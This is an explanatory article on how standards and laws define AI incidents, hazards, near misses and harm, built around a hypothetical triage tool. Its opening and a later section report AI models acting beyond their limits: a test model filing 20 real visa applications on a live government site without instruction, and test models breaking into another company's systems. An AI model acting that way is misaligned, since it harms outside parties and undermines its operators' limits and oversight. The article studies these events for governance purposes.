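# Actual and potential harm in definitions of AI incidents

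## AI incident reporting and the words it uses

AI incident reporting means notifying someone who can act when an AI system has gone wrong (the company that built it, a public authority, or the keepers of a public database). Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had incident reporting, but it is new in AI, and the people building it disagree about which events to report. Some count only events that have harmed someone or something (actual harm). Others also count events that caused no harm but could have, or still might (potential harm). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) surveyed the field in July 2025 and found no consensus on what an AI "incident" is.

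A case from October 2026 shows why a definition that requires harm can be awkward. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. The model had been told to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so it found the real form and used that. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of the applications and said the episode had not compromised its systems. Under a definition that requires harm, there is little or nothing to report. Yet almost any regulator would want to know that a model had moved from a test into a working government process without anyone telling it to.

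### What the reports are for

*Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by Gailmard, Spence and Ho from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), argues for collecting incident reports on the grounds that the most serious risks of advanced systems often emerge only after release, when people use them in ways no tester tried. By then, private companies hold most of the information about how the systems behave. The brief compares this with social media, where platforms had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically and policymakers reacted only once there was a crisis.

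People want incident reports for several purposes. Engineers and regulators can use them to learn how a failure arose and change the design or the procedure. Reports can also give early warning of a dangerous pattern while it is still small, and help hold a firm accountable for what its product did. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains the reporting duty in the EU's AI law, names early warning and accountability among its objectives, along with timely corrective measures by the authorities and public trust.

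Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries where failures can kill, and found that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare. One system can't easily serve both aims, because people who expect a fine for reporting their own mistakes stop reporting them.

American aviation separates incident reporting from enforcement. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes identifying details from the reports. With certain exceptions, the regulator cannot use them in enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The design has been harder to apply to railroads. When the railroad regulator set up a similar programme, also under NASA, only 23 of some 800 railroad companies took part.

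In a 2023 study cited by Wei and Heim, Kesari found that when companies had to tell the state's attorney general about cybersecurity incidents, consumers made on average 10.1% fewer complaints about identity theft, perhaps because the duty deterred careless practice.

AI developers face the same conflict. A candid report describes what failed, when the company noticed and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that the information others need to prevent the next failure is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor needs to build a case.

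Each of these purposes favours a different definition. Someone who wants to learn from incidents will want to include harmless events, if only because there are so many of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and the other 82% or so caused none. A definition that requires actual harm would exclude most of these events. Their value for learning is less certain. Wei and Heim cite research in which reducing near misses also reduced harm, but Woodier, in a doctoral thesis on near misses in patient safety, found limited evidence from other safety-critical industries that learning from them has improved safety. The summary of the World Health Organization's *Patient safety incident reporting and learning systems* (2020) describes the use of hospital reports for true learning as "still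 work in progress".

Using reports to hold people accountable is a reason to define incidents more narrowly. If a report can lead to a penalty, there is a good argument for waiting until an injury has occurred, and in the industries that Wei and Heim studied, compulsory reporting generally applies to severe harm.

Early warning does not fit either definition well. The Commission lists it first among the aims of the EU reporting duty, but the duty begins only after a serious harm has occurred. The warning may therefore help protect others, but it comes too late for the first victim.

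### What depends on the definition

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the main definitions of an AI incident and found that some include unrealised harm while others leave it out. A definition determines which events people look for and record, so databases built on different definitions collect different events, which makes their totals unsafe to compare.

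The definition matters more in law, because it also determines who must report an incident to whom. It contains the reporting trigger, the condition that obliges someone to report once it is met. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, California officials said that the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, and the public learned of the breach without California's law requiring a report.

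Companies can exploit vague or badly drafted reporting rules to avoid disclosure, as examples from older industries show. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers took advantage of unclear rules about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over. The manufacturers denied that defects existed or that the problems were related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the fault in question. Some states' data-breach laws exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, and companies then did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

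The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that overly broad definitions produce so many reports that the important ones get lost. The Forum would keep formal reporting for events above a clear threshold and leave most near misses to voluntary sharing between companies and governments. The Forum is not a neutral party, because its members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which are among the companies that would have to report. Its worry about volume is still real, and Wei and Heim also warn that a threshold set too low can inundate the people who read the reports.

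### Standards, laws and databases

The competing definitions come mostly from three kinds of instrument. A technical standard is a document in which an expert body sets out agreed terms and procedures. Following it is voluntary unless a law adopts it or a contract demands it. Guidance from government agencies often works in much the same way. In the United States the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents after a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms that arise from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now use for advanced AI.)

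Laws are the second kind, and they impose duties. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, those in listed uses such as recruitment, to report "serious incidents" to national authorities. California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents". Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government and give users a channel for complaints. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU, California and New York laws each define a narrower term but leave "incident" undefined.

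Such laws also differ in whose systems they cover. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A duty that binds only the developers of frontier models could miss such a case, even with a careful definition of harm.

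The third kind is the reporting scheme or database, which collects reports of events from anyone who will supply them. The aviation system is one. The best known for AI is the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public and has people review them before adding them. The AIAAIC (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) Repository also accepts public submissions. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes both as voluntary, with different definitions and reporting mechanisms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a third collection, the AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers its cases from news reports. It therefore tends to miss potential harm, because a fault that somebody caught in time seldom makes the news.

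The OECD's definitions do not fit neatly into any of these groups. They are not binding, but other bodies borrow them, so wording that began as a recommendation can end up shaping a legal duty. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an event, seven of them mandatory, as a basis for both compulsory and voluntary schemes. The European Commission seeks to align its monitoring with the OECD's work wherever possible.

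### One triage tool at three stages

A hypothetical case makes the basic terms easier to tell apart. An emergency department uses an AI tool that reads each new patient's symptoms and gives an urgency score. The tool's flaw is that it underrates chest pain.

- Stage 1: the hospital's technicians find the flaw in testing, before the tool has scored a single patient.
- Stage 2: the tool is in use and gives a man with chest pain a low score. The score reaches a nurse, who sees that it is wrong and has a doctor examine him at once.
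- Stage 3: nobody catches the low score. The staff send the man home, where he suffers a heart attack that prompt treatment could have prevented.

In plain terms, harm is injury, loss or damage to someone or something. Only stage 3 involves harm. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, so the flaw is a hazard at every stage, including the first, when it has affected no one.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The OECD's explainer *Name it to tame it* gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk of an explosion is more significant if many people live nearby. By the same reasoning, the triage flaw is riskier in a busy emergency department than in an eye clinic, although the software is identical.

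A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Medicine has long used the idea, and the National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) lists chance, prevention and mitigation as reasons the harm may not occur. Stage 2 is a near miss because the nurse stepped in and prevented the harm.

The term "near miss" is well established, but its definitions still disagree about some cases. Suppose the staff send the man home because of the low score and he turns out to be fine. Under the National Academies' definition, this is still a near miss, with harm avoided this time by luck. Woodier classifies events as an incident rather than a near miss if they reach a patient. These events reached the man, so by that test the hospital has had an incident, even though he was not harmed.

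The instruments disagree most on the word "incident". Wei and Heim use it broadly. In their account, a hazard can lead to a "situation", in which the outside world is exposed to the hazard, and then to an event that causes harm or nearly does. They call the hazard and the situation "issues" and both kinds of event incidents, so the hospital has its first incident at stage 2. The AI Incident Database, which accepts "near harm", would also start there. For the OECD, an AI incident exists only at stage 3, when harm has occurred, and anything earlier is at most an "AI hazard".

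The EU's definition of a "serious incident" also requires that harm has occurred. The Commission's draft guidance lists misclassification as an example of "incidents or malfunctions", so the wrong score at stage 2 would count as one of these, but nobody would have to report it. The draft also gives an example of indirect harm that is very close to stage 3: a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.

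Some definitions of an AI incident do not require harm. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for training and evaluating advanced AI agents. Under these practices, a "control incident" occurs when an agent, without being instructed to, acts in some significant way that undermines the limits or oversight its operator has set up. By Hoefer's account, it counts whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, so an agent can have a near miss without nearly hurting anyone. The agencies did not write this guidance for hospital software, but under its definition the heart attack is not an incident, because the triage tool took no uninstructed action. It produced a score, as its makers intended, and the score was wrong. The 20 visa applications that nobody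 processed very probably do count.

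## Which harms count, and harm to whom

The heart attack at stage 3 of the triage example is harm under every definition in use. The definitions differ on events that physically harm no one, such as damage to a car, an unfair job rejection, or the disclosure of a medical file to a stranger. Such an event may be actual harm, potential harm or no harm, depending on which kinds of harm a definition covers.

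### Definitions from narrow to wide

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, has one of the narrowest definitions of harm, "physical injury or damage to the health of persons". *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) quotes it in a survey of existing terms for the OECD. If a self-driving car hits an empty parked car and nobody is hurt, the damage to the cars does not count as harm under this definition, however much the repairs cost.

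ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises writers of other safety standards, has broadened its definition of harm over time. The first edition, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), covered damage to health or property. The 1999 edition added the environment, and the 2014 edition dropped the word "physical" from "physical injury" (a drilling-industry lexicon, IADC's *Harm*, prints the two wordings together). Under Guide 51, damage to the parked car counts as harm, and so does pollution of a river in the crash. Without "physical", the definition could also cover mental injury, although it does not mention it. New Zealand's workplace safety act of 1992 explicitly included mental harm from work-related stress.

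IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems, covers the same harms as Guide 51 but explicitly mentions death. The 2013 entry for *harm* in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, covers persons, property and livestock but not the rest of the environment. None of these standards mentions discrimination or loss of privacy.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers "physical, material or non-material damage to natural persons". Its examples of damage from a data breach include identity theft, financial loss, discrimination, a damaged reputation and loss of control over one's own data. The GDPR therefore covers more kinds of harm than Guide 51 but fewer kinds of victim. A natural person is a human being, so harm to a company or a river does not count. A NIST guide to protecting personal information, which Perset and colleagues also quote, includes adverse effects on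 organisations.

The OECD's definition of an AI incident is wider than any of these. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out four heads of harm, any one of which is enough:

- (a) injury or other harm to the health of a person or group
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, labour rights or intellectual property
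- (d) damage to property, to communities or to the environment.

Technical standards have also begun to cover rights. CEN/CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, describes a process that covers risks to fundamental rights as well as risks to health and safety. The draft went to the members of CEN, a European standards body, for enquiry in May 2026.

### Psychological, reputational, financial and electoral harm

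The OECD's four categories of harm do not mention psychological, reputational or financial harm, but Perset and Aranda assign each to a category in a set of clarifications. They put psychological harm under health and financial harm under property. Damage to a company's reputation also falls under property, but damage to a person's reputation falls under rights, as do hate speech and disinformation.

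Some countries treat the running of elections as critical infrastructure, so harm to elections falls under (b). In other countries it falls under (d), as harm to communities. It meets the basic definition of an AI incident either way, but the difference makes totals for each category hard to compare between countries.

The category of harm can also affect whether an incident counts as serious. The OECD counts a disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is irreversible, whereas harm to communities just has to be serious. Suppose an AI-generated hoax sends thousands of voters to the wrong polling stations and the authorities repeat the vote a month later. A country that classifies the hoax as a disruption of infrastructure could argue that it was not a serious incident because the repeat vote reversed the disruption, but a country that classifies it as harm to communities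 could not use that argument.

### Eleven dimensions of harm

Perset and Aranda also list eleven dimensions along which harms differ, based on an analysis of more than 30 frameworks and laws. They use "harm" here to include potential harm, so whether the harm has actually happened is one of the eleven dimensions.

A Dutch case helps to tell the dimensions apart. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes how the Dutch tax authority used a risk prediction system to look for welfare fraud and wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits. The families lost their payments, and thousands fell into debt. The system treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, so a disproportionate share of the accused were immigrants.

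| Dimension | Possible values | In the Dutch case |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Physical, psychological, reputational, financial, environmental, public interest, rights | Financial loss and a violation of rights |
| Severity | Any graded scale, such as minor to critical | Serious, if the country judges it so |
| Scope | Individual, group, organisation, institution, society, property, environment | Individual families, and immigrants as a group |
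| Geographic scale | From a single entity to the whole world | National |
| Tangibility | Tangible or intangible | The lost payments are tangible, the unequal treatment is not |
| Quantifiability | Quantifiable or not | An accountant can add up the lost payments |
| Materialisation | Potential or actual | Actual |
| Reversibility | Reversible or not | The state can repay the money but cannot undo the time spent in debt |
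| Recurrence | One-off or cumulative | Cumulative, as each missed payment adds to the debt |
| Impact | Direct (on individuals) or indirect (on a group, society or the environment) | Direct for the families, indirect for immigrants as a group |
| Timeframe | Short, medium or long term | Debt can long outlast the decision behind it |

"Direct" and "indirect" mean something different in the table than in the OECD's definition of an incident, where an AI system may "directly or indirectly" lead to harm. There, the words describe how the harm came about. If a doctor misses a patient's heart condition because of a wrong AI score, the patient is harmed indirectly in the OECD's sense, but the impact is direct in the table's sense because it falls on an individual.

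Scope matters because some harms are visible only in a group. Perset and colleagues point out that bias may be difficult to observe in one person's case. A Dutch family that lost its benefits could not tell from its own case that the model was picking out people with a second nationality.

Harm to society as a whole is even harder to record, because reports describe individual events. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the cases in the AI Incident Database on 13 kinds of harm, but leaves out diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. The OECD's definition allows for a "series of events", and Perset and Aranda expect that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, but someone still has to notice that the events are connected.

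The OECD's 2025 reporting framework, by Perset and colleagues, gives more weight to the type of harm than to who is harmed. Reports must give the type and severity of harm, but the field for affected stakeholders is optional. The framework's list of stakeholders includes children, workers, trade unions and the general public, but not the environment, which appears only as a type of harm.

### Tangible and intangible harm

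Hoffmann and Frase's AI Harm Framework, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides all harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, such as a broken arm, a damaged car or lost income, so an outsider can observe it, verify it and be certain that it occurred. Intangible harm generally cannot be observed directly, even when its cause and effects can. In one of the framework's examples, a child sees a violent video and starts to cry. Others can see the video and the tears but not the harm itself, which could have occurred even if the child had stayed calm.

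The framework's suggested categories of intangible harm are detrimental content, biased treatment, loss of privacy, violations of human or civil rights, and harm to democratic norms. Every harm is either tangible or intangible, but a single event can cause both, as the Dutch case did. An intangible harm can also lead to a tangible one. For instance, psychological harm may result in medical bills.

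CSET separates tangible from intangible harm because people agree more readily about tangible harm. Its annotators worked through about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI-powered camera was supposed to follow the ball during a match in October 2020 but kept following a match official's bald head, so viewers missed the action. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might argue that the fans or the official suffered emotional distress. According to *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), telling tangible from intangible impacts is also "trickier than first meets the eye".

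Whether a harm is tangible does not show how important it is. CSET counts any injury, even scraped skin, as tangible harm, but counts discrimination against thousands of immigrant families as intangible.

The framework calls actual harm a "harm event", which has definitely occurred, and potential harm a "harm issue", which has not occurred but had a reasonable probability of occurring. When Hoffmann and Frase adapted the framework for the AI Incident Database, they kept this distinction only for tangible harm. They found the distinction less clear for intangible harm, and the reports often lacked the detail needed to make it. Their classification therefore cannot separate actual discrimination from possible discrimination, as it can with injuries.

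They also relaxed the rule about victims. Tangible harm must affect a specific, potentially identifiable victim, but for intangible harm, describing the affected group is enough. For example, Google's advertising system showed adverts for criminal-record checks more often on searches for names that suggested a Black person, so the affected group is clear even if nobody can name a person who suffered.

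### When the infringement is the harm

CSET's trouble with intangible harm comes partly from a lack of detail in news reports, but better reports would not remove it. A broken arm becomes an actual harm when the bone breaks. Other harms unfold as a chain of effects, and when they become actual depends on which effect the definition counts as the harm. The Johner Institute, a medical-device consultancy, describes a similar difficulty with ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, which uses Guide 51's definition. It says there is often a chain of causes rather than a single harm, and each link is a harm under the definition.

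A hiring tool might give women lower scores than equally qualified men. Suppose one woman gets a low score, is not interviewed, and misses out on the job and its income. If harm requires a loss, the biased score is only potential harm until she loses that income. She may never be able to prove the loss, because the employer might have preferred another candidate anyway. If unequal treatment is itself the harm, it is actual as soon as the tool scores a real application. Under ISO 26262's definition, she is harmed only if losing the job makes her ill.

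Under both of the OECD's definitions, a violation of rights can make an event an AI incident without proof of any further loss. An early working definition from 2022 covered events that harmed people, property or the environment, or that infringed human rights, including privacy and non-discrimination. The 2024 definition lists violations of rights as a type of harm.

There is a good case for this choice. A right to equal treatment is a right to a fair selection, not to the job, so a woman who would have lost out to a stronger candidate has still suffered what the law forbids. Evidence of unequal treatment is also easier to get, because an auditor can compare the scores of equally qualified men and women. Showing who would have got the job requires reconstructing a decision that the employer never made.

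The main drawback is that deciding whether actual harm occurred becomes a legal judgement. A nurse can see a broken arm, but it may take a lawyer to decide whether a ranking breaks equality law, and the answer can differ between countries. A company that reports such an event also comes close to admitting that it broke the law, so it has a reason to describe the event as something milder.

The OECD's wording may also include breaches that no individual would notice. The GDPR requires some companies to assess the risks to people's rights. If one of these companies runs an AI system without making the assessment, it has breached an obligation meant to protect fundamental rights. That breach alone could be an AI incident on a literal reading of the OECD's wording. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident has a similar clause, and what it covers depends on how the Commission interprets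 it.

If infringements count as harm, actual harm begins earlier, but there can still be potential harm before that point. While a developer is testing a biased hiring tool on invented applications, for example, the bias is a hazard that has not yet harmed any applicant.

Suppose an employer uses face recognition to monitor staff without their knowledge or consent. Perset and colleagues list this example as an AI incident, although they write only that it "could constitute a potential violation" of rules on lawful and transparent use. The harm is actual from the first scan if the infringement itself counts as harm, but if harm requires a loss, it remains potential until the monitoring leads to one, such as an unfair dismissal. Staff who are unaware of the monitoring are not distressed by it, so there is no psychological harm to count either. A definition that requires loss would therefore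 count surveillance that upset the staff as actual harm, but secret surveillance only as potential harm, which seems wrong.

Training a model on copyrighted work may cause harm before the system has any users. Perset and Aranda use it to illustrate harm during development, noting that training on proprietary information could infringe copyright. If infringement alone counts as harm, a developer that unlawfully copies a novel into its training data has done actual harm that day, even if it never releases the model. If the novelist has to show lost sales or licence fees, the harm may remain potential for years. But whether the copying was unlawful depends on the country, and a court may not decide until long afterwards, so the developer may not know whether there has been any harm to report when a report would be due.

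CSET's framework would probably exclude the copying, because it requires a direct link between the harm and the behaviour of an AI system, and it is people who copy a book into a training set. Hoffmann and Frase give a related example that does fit, in which researchers extracted training pictures from image generators. In that case the model's output is a potential violation of the privacy of the people in the pictures.

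Suppose a fault in a medical chatbot exposes its users' conversations, and a stranger downloads them but does nothing further. This is already actual damage on the GDPR's list, which includes loss of control over personal data as a separate item from identity theft and fraud. The list ends with "any other significant economic or social disadvantage", and the word "other" implies that the earlier items are disadvantages too. In NIST's guide, the harm is the adverse effects that people or organisations would experience if confidentiality were breached. On that wording, the leak is only potential harm until those effects occur.

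A definition that requires those effects is hard to apply in practice, because nobody can be sure that a leak has not been exploited. Whoever has the data may be waiting to use it, or may have sold a copy. The GDPR's approach is also hard to apply when a thief takes encrypted files without the key, because it is hard to say that anyone has lost confidentiality.

The leak also shows that a reporting rule limited to actual harm can cover an incident that a rule including near misses leaves out. If the first rule counts infringements of privacy as harm, it covers the downloaded conversations. A rule that includes every near miss but uses ISO 26262's definition of harm would not cover them unless the leak could plausibly have damaged someone's health.

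## How technical standards describe potential harm

Safety engineers mostly deal with potential harm before a product goes on sale. They look for ways it could hurt someone, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. Their standards precisely define terms for the steps that come before harm, which engineers use to assess designs. Rule-makers have borrowed some of these terms, especially "hazard" and "risk", for rules on reporting AI incidents, which apply to events instead.

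### From hazard to harm

The third edition of Guide 51, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines four terms that form a chain.

| Term | Meaning in Guide 51 | In the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | "potential source of harm" | The flaw that makes the tool underrate chest pain |
| Hazardous situation | Exposure of people, property or the environment to a hazard | The flawed tool is in use, and a man with chest pain arrives |
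| Hazardous event | "event that can cause harm" | The tool gives him a low score |
| Harm | Injury, or damage to health, property or the environment | He has a heart attack that prompt treatment could have prevented |

At stage 1, in testing, there is only a hazard. The hazardous situation falls between stages 1 and 2. It begins once patients depend on the tool and could last for months without a wrong score.

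Stages 2 and 3 contain the same hazardous event, the low score, and differ only in whether the nurse catches it. Guide 51 accounts for this difference by listing "the possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm" among the things that determine risk. But it has no separate term for a hazardous event that harmed nobody, so a near miss and a fatal accident can both be hazardous events.

Before 2014, Guide 51 used the term "harmful event". "Hazardous event" suits the definition better because the event only has to be capable of causing harm. The IADC Lexicon entry *Hazardous Event* quotes examples from an ISO standard for offshore platforms, including fire and a release of gas. A gas release is a hazardous event even if the wind disperses the gas and it harms no one.

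Under Guide 51, designers should also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that results from predictable human behaviour. For example, the triage tool's manual may tell staff to examine every patient, but on a busy night a nurse sends people home based on the score alone. The maker could have predicted this, so its assessment should include it. A warning in the manual is not enough, because Guide 51 does not allow information for users to replace a safer design.

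It is less clear whether a wrong score can be a hazard. ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, lists incorrect information among its examples of hazards. The Johner Institute notes that this often causes confusion, because incorrect information cannot harm anyone directly and is only one in a series of causes. Many companies therefore define "hazard" more narrowly. If a hazard must be the last cause before the harm, the hazard in the triage example is the delay in treatment, and the tool's flaw is one of the causes of that delay. Many AI systems produce only information, such as scores, recommendations and text, so a reporting rule that used the narrower definition would miss most of their faults.

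Other standards narrow the term "hazard" in different ways. Perset and colleagues quote ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, which limits hazards to those caused by "malfunctioning behaviour". A dangerously designed driving system that performs as designed might not qualify. The workplace standard ISO 45001, as quoted in ERA's *Hazard*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, covers only sources of injury and ill health. Since a hazard is always a source of harm, a standard that excludes something from "harm" also excludes its sources from "hazard". A hiring tool that is biased against women is hardly a hazard under any of these standards.

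### Two notions of risk

People often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, and the French word *risque* can mean either. According to a vocabulary note from the IEC (2013), *risque d'incendie* means fire hazard, but *risque* also means risk, the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Guide 51 defines risk the same way, as safety engineers usually do.

ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines risk quite differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what was expected, good or bad. According to Perset and colleagues, ISO/IEC 22989, which sets out AI terminology, repeats this definition, and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks, adopts it by reference.

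Suppose a hospital buys the triage tool to cut waiting times by a fifth. Under ISO 31000, the chance that waiting times fall by a third is a risk, because it is a deviation from what the hospital expected. The chance that the supplier delivers late is also a risk. The chance of a missed heart attack is a risk only if patients' health is among the hospital's objectives. ISO's risk vocabulary, Guide 73, lists health and safety and environmental goals as possible objectives but does not require them. A supplier whose only stated objective is to win ten hospital contracts could therefore follow this definition and list harm to patients only as a possible cause of lawsuits.

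The wider definition is useful to managers, who have to weigh benefits against dangers. It also lets an organisation that makes fair treatment one of its objectives count discrimination as a risk, which is difficult under Guide 51. But it is a poor basis for a duty to report potential harm, because it defines risk by the organisation's objectives rather than by what could happen to other people.

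The definition of risk in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework falls between those in ISO 31000 and Guide 51. It combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, which may be positive, as in ISO 31000. For negative consequences, it defines risk by the magnitude of the harm and its likelihood, which is close to Guide 51. NIST's older guide to risk assessments covers only threats.

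### Twenty expected harms and no event

Suppose a group of hospitals uses the triage tool on 200,000 patients a year, and each patient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of suffering harm from a wrong score. The expected number of harms is the number of patients multiplied by the probability:

200,000 × 1/10,000 = 20 harms a year

This figure is already valid on the morning the hospitals switch the tool on, when it has not yet scored anyone.

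Guide 51 makes the probability of harm depend on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. With some invented numbers, the 1 in 10,000 could break down like this:

- One patient in 20 has chest pain, so the flaw exposes 10,000 people a year.
- The tool underrates 2% of them, which makes 200 hazardous events.
- Staff catch nine out of ten wrong scores in time, which leaves 180 near misses and 20 harms.

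The 20 is an average. If the errors are independent, the real number will usually be between 11 and 29. The average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. Another tool might work perfectly except for a 1 in 10 chance each year of a faulty update that harms 200 patients at once. The expected number of patients harmed is again 20 a year, but the tool would harm no one in most years and 200 in a year with a faulty update. Guide 51 defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity but does not specify that the two should be multiplied, so an assessor can treat the faulty update as worse.

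A risk figure is useful for deciding whether to put the tool into service, but it cannot by itself trigger a report. A duty to report needs something that happens at a particular time, so that a deadline can run from it, and the expected 20 harms a year is the same from one day to the next. The figure also does not identify any particular event. When the nurse at stage 2 catches a low score, that is one of the 180 near misses already included in the estimate, so the estimate does not change.

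A law could set a threshold and require a report whenever a system's risk exceeds it. It could not set the threshold at zero, because Guide 51 accepts that all products carry some risk. Designers aim for "tolerable risk", a level that depends on the current values of society and on what is achievable. Whether a triage tool exceeds that level depends on the tool as a whole, and if it does, the right response may be to withdraw it. A regulator would want to assess this before the tool goes into use rather than wait for an incident report.

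The company would also have to estimate the figure itself. In the example, the result depends heavily on how many wrong scores the nurses catch. If they catch 19 out of 20 instead of 18, the expected number of harms falls from 20 to 10. A company that wanted to stay under a threshold could overestimate how many the nurses catch. Nobody could correct that estimate without counting the wrong scores, which would require somebody to report them.

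Risk can still be part of a reporting trigger if the rule ties it to an event. The estimate above implies about 17 wrong scores a month. If staff catch 60 in January, the estimate was almost certainly too low, and a reporting deadline can run from the day the hospitals discover this. A rule could require a report of that discovery even if no patient has been harmed.

### Three kinds of potential harm

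"Potential harm" can refer to a condition, an event that may still cause harm, or an event that could have caused harm but no longer can. A reporting rule has to treat these three differently because they differ in when a deadline could start and what a report could achieve.

A standing condition is a lasting feature of a system or its surroundings that could lead to harm. Perset and colleagues give two examples: poor training data, which could produce a biased or ineffective system, and a system's ability to draw conclusions without human review, which is a matter of how people use the system and not a fault in the model. Such conditions can stay hidden for a long time. *Incorporating AI incident reporting into telecommunications law and policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes a flaw in the data behind a telecom network's AI. The system would seem to work perfectly in the operator's standard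 tests, but after deployment it could give worse service to everyone outside one diagonal path across the area. No event marks the start of such a condition, so a duty to report it can only begin when someone finds it.

Some events have not yet caused harm but still might. In the triage example, the staff have sent the man home with an untreated heart condition, but he feels well enough and has not yet been harmed. If the hospital finds the mistake that evening, it can telephone him. A report is most useful at this stage because it can still protect the person in danger, but it has to be quick, and a 15-day deadline would be too long to help him.

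In other events, the danger has already passed. When the nurse catches the low score and a doctor treats the man at once, the score can no longer hurt him. The 20 unprocessed visa applications from Anthropic's test can probably no longer hurt anyone either. A report of such an event comes too late to protect anyone from it and is useful mainly for learning.

One case can involve all three. The flaw is a standing condition, the low score that sends the man home is an event that may still harm him, and a timely telephone call makes that event a near miss. The flaw remains and could affect the next patient with chest pain. If hospital staff record the near miss as closed because the man is safe, they have dealt with the event but not the flaw, and the near miss may be the only sign of it they get before somebody is hurt.

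The standards do not separate the three very well. Guide 51's "event that can cause harm" covers the low score both while the man is in danger and after the danger has passed. ISO 26262 uses the term "safety anomaly" for conditions that deviate from expectations and can lead to harm, which fits the flaw better than the score. Perset and colleagues report that the OECD's experts at first ranked near misses separately from hazards but later merged them because it was hard to determine objectively how close an event had come to causing harm. That is a fair objection to measuring closeness, but it is usually easier to tell whether the danger is over. The danger from the leaked chatbot conversations, however, may never clearly end.

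### What recent AI standards add

The best-known recent AI standards are mostly about how organisations should manage their AI. These include ISO/IEC 42001, which *A five-layer framework for AI governance* describes as the first standard for AI management systems, and the draft European standard on AI risk management. Another, ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people and society. Two other recent standards, one from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, and one from India, deal directly with incident reporting.

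ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) takes its definition of an AI hazard from the OECD. The definition covers any "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm, including violations of rights. This is much broader than Guide 51's definition of a hazard. It includes the triage tool's flaw and the low score, whether the man is still in danger or already safe. It also includes the biased hiring tool, which hardly fits Guide 51's definition.

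ETSI also defines a "serious AI hazard", one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. The list of harms that make a hazard serious comes from the OECD, while the list for a serious incident comes from the EU AI Act, and only the first includes serious harm to communities. Suppose AI-generated rumours threaten to turn two groups in a town against each other. That danger is a serious AI hazard. If the groups do stop trusting each other, but nobody breaks the law or damages property, the result is an incident but not a serious one, unless it is bad enough to count as a disaster. For breaches of fundamental rights law, the hazard definition is the stricter one. A possible breach has to be serious to count as a serious hazard, but an actual breach can count as a serious incident without being serious itself. The drafters probably did not intend either mismatch, but combining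 definitions from two sources carries this risk.

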